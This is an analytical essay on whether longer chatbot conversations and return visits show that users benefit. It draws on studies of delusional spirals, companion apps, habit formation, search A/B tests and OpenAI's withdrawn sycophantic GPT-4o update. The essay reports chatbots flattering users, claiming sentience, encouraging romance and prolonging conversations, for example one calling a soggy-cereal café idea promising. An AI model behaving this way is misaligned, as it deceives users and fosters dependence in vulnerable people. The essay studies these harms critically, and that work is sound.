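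Absorption in a chatbot can also be seriously harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some came to believe that they had made great scientific discoveries or that the chatbot was conscious, and one died by suicide while messaging with it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

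The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses romantic interest" and "the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient". One of Google's Gemini models read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. For each code and message, the researchers then estimated how many messages remained in the conversation, controlling for the message's position in it. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent them. They continued for more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

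The calculation can't show that romantic messages keep people talking, because it compares messages at similar relative positions in their conversations. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has only 10. The calculation therefore largely tests whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. Such messages may prolong conversations, but long conversations also leave more time for romance to develop, and a lonely user may be more inclined both to stay and to express affection. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations.

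The study's sample was also selected for harm, since many participants came from a support group and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore can't show how often long or romantic conversations harm people in general. The results also depend heavily on a few people, since two of the 19 logs contain 48% of the messages.

Even in this group, most conversations were not especially long. The median was 14 messages, counting both sides, not far above the ten on Chai's app. One participant had a conversation of 1,542 messages but a median of only six. A company looking for such users by typical conversation length could easily miss them. Their total use stands out much more, and several exchanged over 25,000 messages, but a programmer who relies on an assistant all day may also have a very high total.

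### Setting the length in advance

In ordinary logs, the task, the model and the user all affect how long a conversation lasts. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, removed most of these influences by setting the length themselves. They built one GPT-4 chatbot that answered immediately and another that first asked three, five or seven follow-up questions. Each of 24 people put three questions to each chatbot. Earlier raters had considered some of the questions well suited to conversation, such as what to do when feeling lost in life, but not others, such as what a newsstand is.

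The table shows average ratings out of 5 for the questions suited to conversation. The outside raters were crowd workers who read the transcripts.

| Follow-up questions | Users' satisfaction | Helpfulness, rated by users | Helpfulness, rated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 3.57 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| 7 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 3.89 |

The outside raters saw little difference in quality. They gave the longest conversations the lowest score for helpfulness, while the users gave them the highest. The users may have judged better because they could tell whether the advice fitted their situation. Or they may have enjoyed being asked about themselves and rated the advice more generously. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations, and the users' average for seven questions comes from only 12 conversations.

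For the other questions, extra turns brought no clear gain. Users rated their satisfaction at 4.36 when they got an immediate answer and between 4.13 and 4.20 when they answered follow-up questions first. One participant preferred immediate answers when in a hurry and follow-up questions when a situation was complex. Huang and colleagues also tried asking ten or more follow-up questions in a pilot, but participants got tired.

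The experiment was small and used a model from 2023, so it can't rule out modest effects of length on quality. It does suggest that lengthening a conversation doesn't reliably improve it, since the benefit depended on the question and on who was judging.

### Clues in the transcript

A company that reads its transcripts, or has a model read them, can find clues that length doesn't provide, though none is reliable by itself. Corrections suggest the assistant got something wrong, and repeated rephrasing suggests the user still hasn't got what they need. New subtopics suggest the user is exploring. Flattery and declarations of love may mean the user is absorbed.

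Corrections are useful when they appear, but users often don't make them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and in only 12% was the failure plainly visible. (The rest were mixed.)

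The 79% figure exaggerates the problem for long conversations. Most conversations in the sample had only one turn, so the user had no chance to react to the answer. Among multi-turn conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained ending, but some people who leave this way may have got what they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on 94% of the basic labels, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

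Even if users complain about half of all failures, silence is weak evidence of success. Suppose that 30 out of 100 multi-turn conversations fail, as in the student sample, and that nobody complains about a success. Then 85 conversations contain no complaint, and 15 of those are failures. The absence of a complaint therefore lowers the chance of failure only from 30% to about 18%.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-turn requests. Failures became much rarer, but most of the remaining ones were still invisible. This is expected because these conversations contain no reply from the user, and it is little evidence of whether today's users speak up in longer chats.

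Rephrasing was among the best clues to whether a web searcher was struggling, and by the end of a session, changes between queries were the most important signal. Rephrasing is harder to interpret in chat. A person who asks for three versions of a wedding speech may be unhappy with the first two or may want to choose between them. On Pinterest, Luo and colleagues improved the detection of struggling by about 5% by adjusting measures of effort for the searcher's likely frame of mind, such as whether they were serious or playful. A similar adjustment might help interpret the wedding speech requests, though a chat company would first have to work out the user's frame of mind.

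New subtopics can mislead in the other direction. They were a good sign in search, but one person in the delusional-spiral study moved from drugs to misdiagnoses of mental illness to supposed discoveries in math and physics, and then tried to found a church. Someone looking only at the subtopics might mistake this for healthy curiosity.

In those logs, the chatbots often flattered users, ascribing grand significance to them or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much more common this is than in ordinary chats, where assistants may also overpraise ideas. The automated labels are also error-prone. When people checked a sample of messages across all 28 codes, they confirmed only 61% of the labels the model had applied. The code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities was among those most strongly linked to longer conversations, but the model's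 agreement with human judges on that code was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08).

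## Does coming back show that the assistant was useful?

OpenAI reads return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but of the two people with the insurance claim, only the first came back after getting help.

### Reasons to return and reasons not to

People come back to an assistant for at least seven reasons:

- They had a good experience and have a new task. Someone whose appeal letter worked returns for help with a lease.
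- The old task is still unsolved. Someone whose letter cites the wrong clause returns to try again.
- They have a habit. Someone opens the assistant whenever the kettle is on, with nothing particular to ask.
- They depend on it. Someone who has talked to a companion app in bed every night for a year can no longer fall asleep without it, and wishes they could.
- They get a notification. A phone buzzes with a message from an AI character, and its owner taps it.
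- Their employer requires it. A firm tells its staff to use the assistant every day and checks that they do.
- They have no alternative. A bank closes its phone line, so customers have to ask the chatbot.

Several of these reasons can apply to one visit. A programmer may open an assistant because it is good, because she always does, and because her manager looks at the usage figures. Habit isn't bad in itself. Many people check the weather every morning without thinking about it and are glad they do.

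Users may stop coming back because they no longer need the assistant. Someone asking about an insurance claim has no more questions once the insurer pays. A student who learns to write spreadsheet formulas stops asking for them. Someone who talked to a companion app through a lonely winter makes friends in the spring. A retention figure doesn't distinguish these users from one who gave up in disgust.

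People an assistant failed can even be more likely to return than people it helped. Suppose it helps 60 of its 100 users. Half of those 60 have another task within the month and return. Of the 40 it failed, three-quarters return to try again. So 60 users return, and only half of them got help the first time, compared with 75% of those who didn't return. If the company then improves the assistant so that it helps 80 people, and each group returns at the same rate as before, the number who return falls from 60 to 55.

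The result reverses if people give up more easily. If only a quarter of the unhelped users try again, the same improvement raises the number who return from 40 to 45. For a similar reason, long-run returns should be better evidence of usefulness than next-day returns. Many next-day returns may be second attempts, but few people keep retrying a failed task for six months.

### The case for inferring usefulness from returns

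The best argument for using return rates is that people can compare assistants and leave. Several assistants are free, switching takes a minute, and someone who has used one for half a year has a fair idea of what it does for them. People also usually decide to return when they are away from the conversation. It is easier to recognize the next morning that two hours of chatting were a waste than it is during an absorbing chat, when the next reply is seconds away. Bing has used sessions per user to judge changes for much the same reason.

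In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a statistical method for platforms that recommend content. They accept that impulses, such as grabbing one's phone to check for notifications, can also bring people back. But they assume that the impulsive pull of a visit fades quickly because people get bored, while the visit's usefulness keeps bringing them back for longer.

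In their model, each visit temporarily makes further visits more likely. If time is measured in days, the extra visits per day at time *t* after a visit are:

Extra visit rate = *M* · *a* · e^(−*at*) + *U* · *b* · e^(−*bt*)

A visit leads directly to an average of *M* further visits because of its moreishness and *U* because of its usefulness. These effects fade at rates *a* and *b* respectively, and the key assumption is that *a* is larger than *b*, so the effect of moreishness fades faster. The user's overall visit rate is a constant background rate plus the sum of these effects from all past visits.

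Suppose a visit is much more moreish than useful, with *M* = 0.4 and *U* = 0.1, and the speeds are *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, as in most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations. Right after the visit, impulse adds 1.6 visits per day and usefulness adds 0.1. A day later, impulse adds about 0.03 and usefulness about 0.04. After two days, usefulness adds 25 times as much as impulse. Returns within hours therefore mostly reflect how moreish a visit was, and returns days later mostly reflect how useful it was. The method compares what happens after visits with different content to estimate what each person finds moreish and what they find useful.

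Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will reveal both what the user found moreish and what they found useful, as long as the two speeds differ. If the speeds are equal, the two curves have the same shape and only the sum of *M* and *U* affects the visit rate. In their simulations with equal speeds, the estimates of what the user found moreish and useful were very poor.

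The data can separate a fast-fading cause of returns from a slow-fading one, but they cannot show which is usefulness. That label comes from the proof's assumption that *a* is larger than *b*. If a person's habit fades more slowly than the usefulness of their visits, the method will mistake the habit for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction.

Chat creates further problems for the model, which allows a visit to bring people back by being moreish or useful, but not by failing. If someone fails to fix their lease on Monday and tries again on Wednesday and Friday, the later visits could look like the slow-fading effect of a useful visit on Monday. The proof also assumes that the content of a visit does not depend on when earlier visits happened. In chat it often does, since a person who returns after ten minutes is probably continuing the same task.

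Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. These tests show that the estimation works when the assumptions are true, but not whether the assumptions are true of real people. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits, all for one simulated user. A real person who visited three times a day would need more than 900 years to make that many visits, so a company would have to pool data from similar people, an option Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

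Even so, the method is more careful than counting returns. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform trying to maximize its daily active users might do so by making sessions so tempting that people come back on impulse alone. They expect their method to be a better guide than engagement measures even if its model is only roughly right, and they cite earlier research in which usefulness and long-term retention were correlated. That seems plausible for the average user, but a correlation across users can hold even if a minority return for reasons they regret.

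### Heavy users and complex tasks

Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* describes a random sample of 45,000 anonymous users of Bing Chat, the company's chat assistant, in May 2024. It classes users with one active session a week as light, those with two or three as medium, and those with four or more as heavy. A language model labeled the conversations.

Heavy users had the largest share of "knowledge work", such as software design or business planning, and did the greatest number of complex tasks. Light users more often looked up simple facts. Microsoft concludes that people who do more professional and complex tasks are more likely to keep using the tool and to use it more.

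This fits the idea that people return because the assistant helps with difficult work, and it counts somewhat against the idea that most heavy users were just passing the time. But Microsoft measured the tasks and the number of sessions over the same month, so the data don't show which came first. People's jobs could explain both the kind of task and the number of sessions, since a programmer has complex tasks every working day and an occasional user may have none. People with more sessions will also tend to do a greater number of complex tasks, though this wouldn't explain the larger share of knowledge work.

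The complexity label also doesn't measure benefit. It reflects how demanding a task would be for a person working without AI, so it is the same whether the assistant does the task well or badly. A programmer who returns four times to fix one piece of broken code could count as a heavy user doing complex work. Microsoft did estimate satisfaction and found that novices were the least satisfied, but it compared people by expertise rather than by how often they returned.

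Microsoft also found that complex tasks rose from about 36% of novices' chats in January 2024 to 67% in August, and took this to mean that novices were learning. However, a "novice" here is someone who seems unfamiliar with the topic of a conversation. Someone who learns the topic should stop being labeled a novice, so the rise might instead reflect new users arriving with harder tasks.

### Habits that last for weeks

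The method in *System-2 Recommenders* works only if the unhelpful reasons for returning fade quickly. Research on smartphones provides the best evidence that they may not. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) distinguish between habit formation, where using something today increases the desire to use it later, and self-control problems, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. They define digital addiction as the combination of the two.

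They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested each of the two parts of the definition with its own random assignment.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes a day less.

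To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use and kept those limits in place until the study ended. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants spent about half of that time on other phone apps.

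The model combines these results through a "habit stock", a running total of past use that partly fades every three weeks. If *s* is the stock and *x* is daily use, then:

Next period's stock = *ρ*(*s* + *x*)

Daily use = base use + *λs* + minutes added by temptation

The experiment gives values of about 0.30 for *ρ* and 1.15 for *λ*, so an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about a third of a minute a day in the next. If use stays constant for long enough, the stock settles at about 0.43 times daily use (*ρ*/(1−*ρ*)). Habit then accounts for about 49% of daily use (1.15 × 0.43), and base use and temptation account for the rest, so each minute of temptation leads to roughly two minutes of actual use.

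The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which Allcott and colleagues take as the direct effect of temptation. They estimate that self-control problems account for twice that, or 48 minutes, which is 31% of the 153 minutes a day that participants spent on these apps before the experiment.

The bonus group cut back because of the money, not because the apps had become less useful, yet they were still using the apps less three to six weeks after the payments ended. Past use can evidently raise later use for weeks. A method that treats every slow-fading cause of use as "usefulness" would include this effect, even when the original use came from temptation.

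That doesn't make all the habit-driven use bad. Allcott and colleagues stress that habit formation can be rational, since people may have learned to use an app better or built up connections with friends there. It is the limits that suggest people wanted to avoid some of the use. The model predicts that the limits will reduce use more and more as the habit stock falls, but in the data their effect shrank slightly over the twelve weeks. The study also measured minutes on social media and browsers early in the coronavirus pandemic, not visits to chatbots, so the 31% shouldn't be applied directly to chatbot use.

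A companion app doesn't necessarily create a strong habit in people who didn't choose it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. The researchers predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, judged by how much people used each one after the study. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the trial and gives the number of participants as 183, reports that the word games were more habit-forming over the following four weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who seek out a companion app may respond differently.

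### Wanting without liking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people stop wanting a chatbot when its appeal fades. They draw on a distinction in psychology between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less.

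In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model by adjusting its internal activity, a technique called steering. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant being warm, joking, talking about its supposed feelings and showing interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version and to either emotional topics or British politics. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation, and the researchers surveyed them a month later.

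People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both kinds and stayed stable. This part of the result supports Agarwal and colleagues, since pleasure faded faster than perceived usefulness.

But wanting did not fade as the pleasure did. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had talked to these versions also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, even though they hadn't found these versions more helpful.

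The researchers then sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more over time | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But about 68% of people wanted the AI more and about 41% liked it less, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% would fall into this group. The actual share is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

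The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the dependency pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they often are on companion apps, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

Although people wanted the AI more, their well-being did not measurably improve. After a month, emotional and social health were practically the same for the relationship-seeking and cold versions. Compared with talking about politics, talking about emotional topics raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points but left their emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political conversations did some good. People who had them ended the month in slightly better emotional health than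 those who had only one conversation, although the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

The trial did not observe voluntary returns, because the schedule determined when people talked to the AI. Feeling sad at the end or intending to use a companion later is not the same as opening an app. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They were not significantly more likely to do so with the relationship-seeking versions overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

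### Do heavy users become lonelier, or do lonely people use chatbots more?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Because they had asked everyone to come back daily, a next-day return mainly showed that a participant was following instructions.

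Participants had some choice about how long to stay. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores, age and gender, those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The coefficient for daily time was 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), −0.05 for socializing (0 to 5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5).

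Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take breaks. But the idea stalled for months, and three employees said that some of their colleagues had doubts about the study's sample size and rigor.

The study's main weakness for judging whether heavy use causes harm is that the researchers randomly assigned the format and topic but not the amount of use. Suppose a participant becomes lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to ChatGPT more after her partner moves out in the second week. Adjusting for her initial loneliness doesn't help, because the change came later. Her data would look the same if the extra chatting had made her lonelier.

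The random assignments offer only limited help with this problem. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. This doesn't show that time itself is harmless, because the voice also changed how long people stayed, so people with equal use weren't necessarily similar. A text user who spent six minutes a day may have been unusually keen, whereas that much use was typical with the voice.

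Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

The link between time spent with the chatbot and emotional dependence was stronger for people assigned non-personal topics, such as how history shaped technology, than for those who chose their own. The researchers suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. Using an assistant for practical tasks therefore doesn't rule out dependence, including among Microsoft's heavy users.

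Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots and 108 had stopped. Most companies would be pleased with that retention rate, but everyone in the study had already used the app for more than a month when the study began.

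People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later (odds ratio 1.95). Neither using them mainly for companionship nor confiding in them predicted who would stay. Those who were more engaged at the follow-up had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier, and spent less time with other people in person.

The estimated effect is small. People whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive had about 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being a year later through continued use, and there was no significant direct link between initial use and later well-being. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost their job halfway through the year might have felt worse,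 gone out less and used the app more as a result.

The 63% dropout rate adds to the uncertainty. Most of it came from people leaving the survey platform, but people who started with higher well-being or more intensive use were also less likely to complete the follow-up. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for differences they didn't measure.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who had used companion chatbots for longer used them more intensively, and suggested that using them might lead people to use them more. But if light users are more likely to quit, those who remain will use the chatbots more intensively on average, even if nobody's use has increased.

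The same study found that people with smaller social networks did not use chatbots more intensively overall, which is some evidence against the simplest version of reverse causation. But a person can have many friends and still feel lonely, so this doesn't settle whether loneliness leads to heavier use.

A more direct test is to have people stop using the assistant. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) compared people who gave up ChatGPT for a period with a control group. Those who stopped became less lonely and interacted more with others. If lonely people used ChatGPT more but it had no effect on them, stopping should have made no difference. Loneliness may still lead people to use chatbots, but using ChatGPT also seems to make people lonelier.

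The reduction in loneliness did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day. It was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because the assistant had become more a part of their routines. A company would count these people as its most loyal users. They may also have gone without useful help during the break, so the fall in loneliness doesn't show whether they were better off overall.

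## Can an A/B test on length or returns show that users benefit?

The surveys of heavy users didn't establish whether chatbots had changed people's lives or people had turned to chatbots after their lives changed. A company can avoid this problem when it changes its own product by running an A/B test. If it randomly assigns 200,000 users to the old or new version, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of lonely people, programmers and people with insurance claims. If conversations are then 10% longer with the new version, and that difference is larger than chance would explain, the new version caused the increase.

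An A/B test with random assignment can show that a change made conversations longer, but not that the longer conversations are better for users. A version that teaches people more and a version that makes more mistakes can both lengthen conversations.

### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an extreme case, a test on Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. The bug seemed to advance both of the Bing executives' main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

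People searched more because their first search hadn't worked. They clicked on more ads because the ads now looked good next to the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere. They point out that if the short-term figures were a sound guide, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose.

To find a better measure, they split the number of distinct queries into three factors:

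Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

In an A/B test, the number of users is uninformative because the company decides how many people get each version. The other two factors can rise for very different reasons, and a total doesn't show which of them rose.

The same calculation works for chat, with turns in place of queries. Suppose the average user of an assistant has 4 sessions a month of 5 turns each, or 20 turns in total. The company releases a new version that makes a mistake in every other session, and the user needs one more turn to correct it. Sessions now average 5.5 turns, so monthly turns per user rise by 10%, from 20 to 22, even though no one is better served.

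A version that people liked enough to come back 10% more often would also produce 22 turns (4.4 sessions of 5 turns). If it also saved people half a turn per session, the total would be 19.8, slightly below the original 20. A company that judged versions by total turns would then choose the version with the mistakes over the one that people liked and that saved them time.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend trying to raise sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. They would lower queries per session, but only if people still complete their tasks, since a short session can also mean someone gave up. They would rather count tasks than sessions, because one task can take several sessions, but tasks are harder to identify in a log. They also assume that a better experience will eventually attract more users, which an A/B test can't check.

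### Making search worse on purpose

Microsoft researchers also tested how sessions per user change when search quality drops. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million users of a large search engine. Half of them got results from an older, worse ranking algorithm. Someone who searched for "yahoo email", for example, no longer got Yahoo's email page as the first result.

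Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, then began to fall. The fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A company that ran the test for three days and followed the advice to maximize sessions per user would have chosen the worse algorithm.

Over the whole experiment, people given deliberately worse results were active on only 0.3% fewer days, but many of them never noticed the decline because the top few results for many queries stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 people who first ran into badly degraded results after the third week. Compared with similar people who had the normal algorithm, their sessions fell by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% later.

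These people also changed what they searched for. Before, about 40% of their queries were simple ones, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook. By day 40, 64% were. Song and colleagues conclude that people had stopped trusting the search engine with harder questions. Similarly, a person who no longer trusts a chat assistant with tax questions might still open it every day to ask for synonyms, so the return rate would hardly reflect what they had lost.

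On the whole, the experiment supports Kohavi and colleagues, since people eventually came back less often to a worse search engine. But searchers can usually tell when they haven't found Yahoo's email page. The recommendation is harder to apply when people enjoy what makes a product worse.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was such a case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed it for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

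Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought something was wrong with it. A team member told the Times that HH praised users too lavishly and did too much to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to restore the previous version.

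In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree). OpenAI confirms that the A/B test looked good and that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It says it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision.

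OpenAI doesn't mention daily returns in that account. It says only that it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests, so the claim that HH won on daily returns comes only from the four employees. The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

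HH did well on roughly the measure that Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising. Their other rule, about shorter sessions, might have revealed a problem if HH also lengthened conversations, but neither account reports their length. The cereal café example shows how a worse answer can bring someone back. An encouraging reply might have led to a week of work on the menu, when an honest one would have ended the matter in one turn.

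The A/B test was also a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested it partly by whether users liked it. If people tend to reward flattery, both steps will favor a flattering model, no matter how many users are in the test.

The episode doesn't prove that HH left the average user worse off, because HH was the default for only a few days and the people who complained were not a random sample. Perhaps most users would have kept enjoying it. The case against HH came from people who read its replies and judged their quality, which the return rate does not measure.

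Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the better of two replies. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on internal tests of skills such as science and reasoning. Yet one of them described the resulting rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. This suggests that returns can rise sharply without much gain in ability, although a science test wouldn't show whether a model had become better at drafting emails. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems.

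Daily use remained a target after the withdrawal. In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 its default model. The company later said that GPT-5 was over two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. But in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI's spokesperson describes the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

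An assistant's average daily users can rise 5% without any new users. If 3,000 people each use it on 10 days out of 30, it averages 1,000 daily users. If the same people use it on 10.5 days, it averages 1,050. That is about one more day of use per person every two months, which could be spent completing a useful task or being told that a weak business idea will work.

### Length and returns together

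Neither length (turns per session) nor return rate can show on its own whether users benefit, so a company might hope to find out by using both. Each measure can go up or down, which gives four combinations.

| Turns per session | Return rate | How users could be better off | How users could be worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | They trust the assistant with harder tasks, finish them and bring more. | The assistant flatters them, so they stay longer and come back for more. |
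| Up | Down | The assistant deals with the whole problem in one sitting, so they don't need a second. | They need more attempts to get an answer and eventually give up on the assistant. |
| Down | Up | They get answers faster and so use the assistant for more things. | They get incomplete answers, leave, and have to come back when the answers don't work. |
| Down | Down | They learn to do the task themselves and need only the odd quick check. | They stop trusting the assistant with anything difficult and drift away. |

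This problem occurs in practice. In the search experiment, the same bad algorithm produced three of the four combinations at different times or in different users. In the first three days, queries per session and sessions per user were both up. Later, queries per session were still up, but sessions per user were down. Song and colleagues found that people who had lost trust in the search engine ended up with fewer queries per session and fewer sessions.

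Some combinations of results may still be stronger evidence of benefit than others. Suppose half of all changes to an assistant help users and the other half harm them. If 40% of the helpful changes and 30% of the harmful ones raise both conversation length and return rates, then seeing both rise increases the chance that a change is helpful from 50% to 57%. These numbers are invented. To interpret its results, a company would need the real ones, which it can learn only by measuring benefit in some other way for at least a sample of changes.

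Session length and return rate are also related. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares longer and shorter sessions on a content platform, using nine cut-offs from 2 to 38 minutes. At every cut-off, people came back sooner after the longer sessions. This is only a correlation, and keen users probably stay longer and return sooner. But if a change that lengthens sessions also tends to bring people back sooner, a rise in both measures is not two independent signs that users benefit.

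### Do longer tests help?

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Many people would draw the same lesson from the search experiment, where waiting two weeks reversed the result.

Such reversals seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts didn't consider it a common problem for an effect to change direction over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which novelty or unfamiliarity turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction.

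The size of an effect changes more often. People may try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to how a social media platform ranks content can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

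The workshop's list of exceptions is less reassuring for chat companies because it prominently includes changes to content quality. Facebook left some users with fewer of the ranking rules that demote things like clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes an older case, in which YouTube went from maximizing clicks alone to counting watch time too. Clicks fell in the short term, but more users stayed in the long term.

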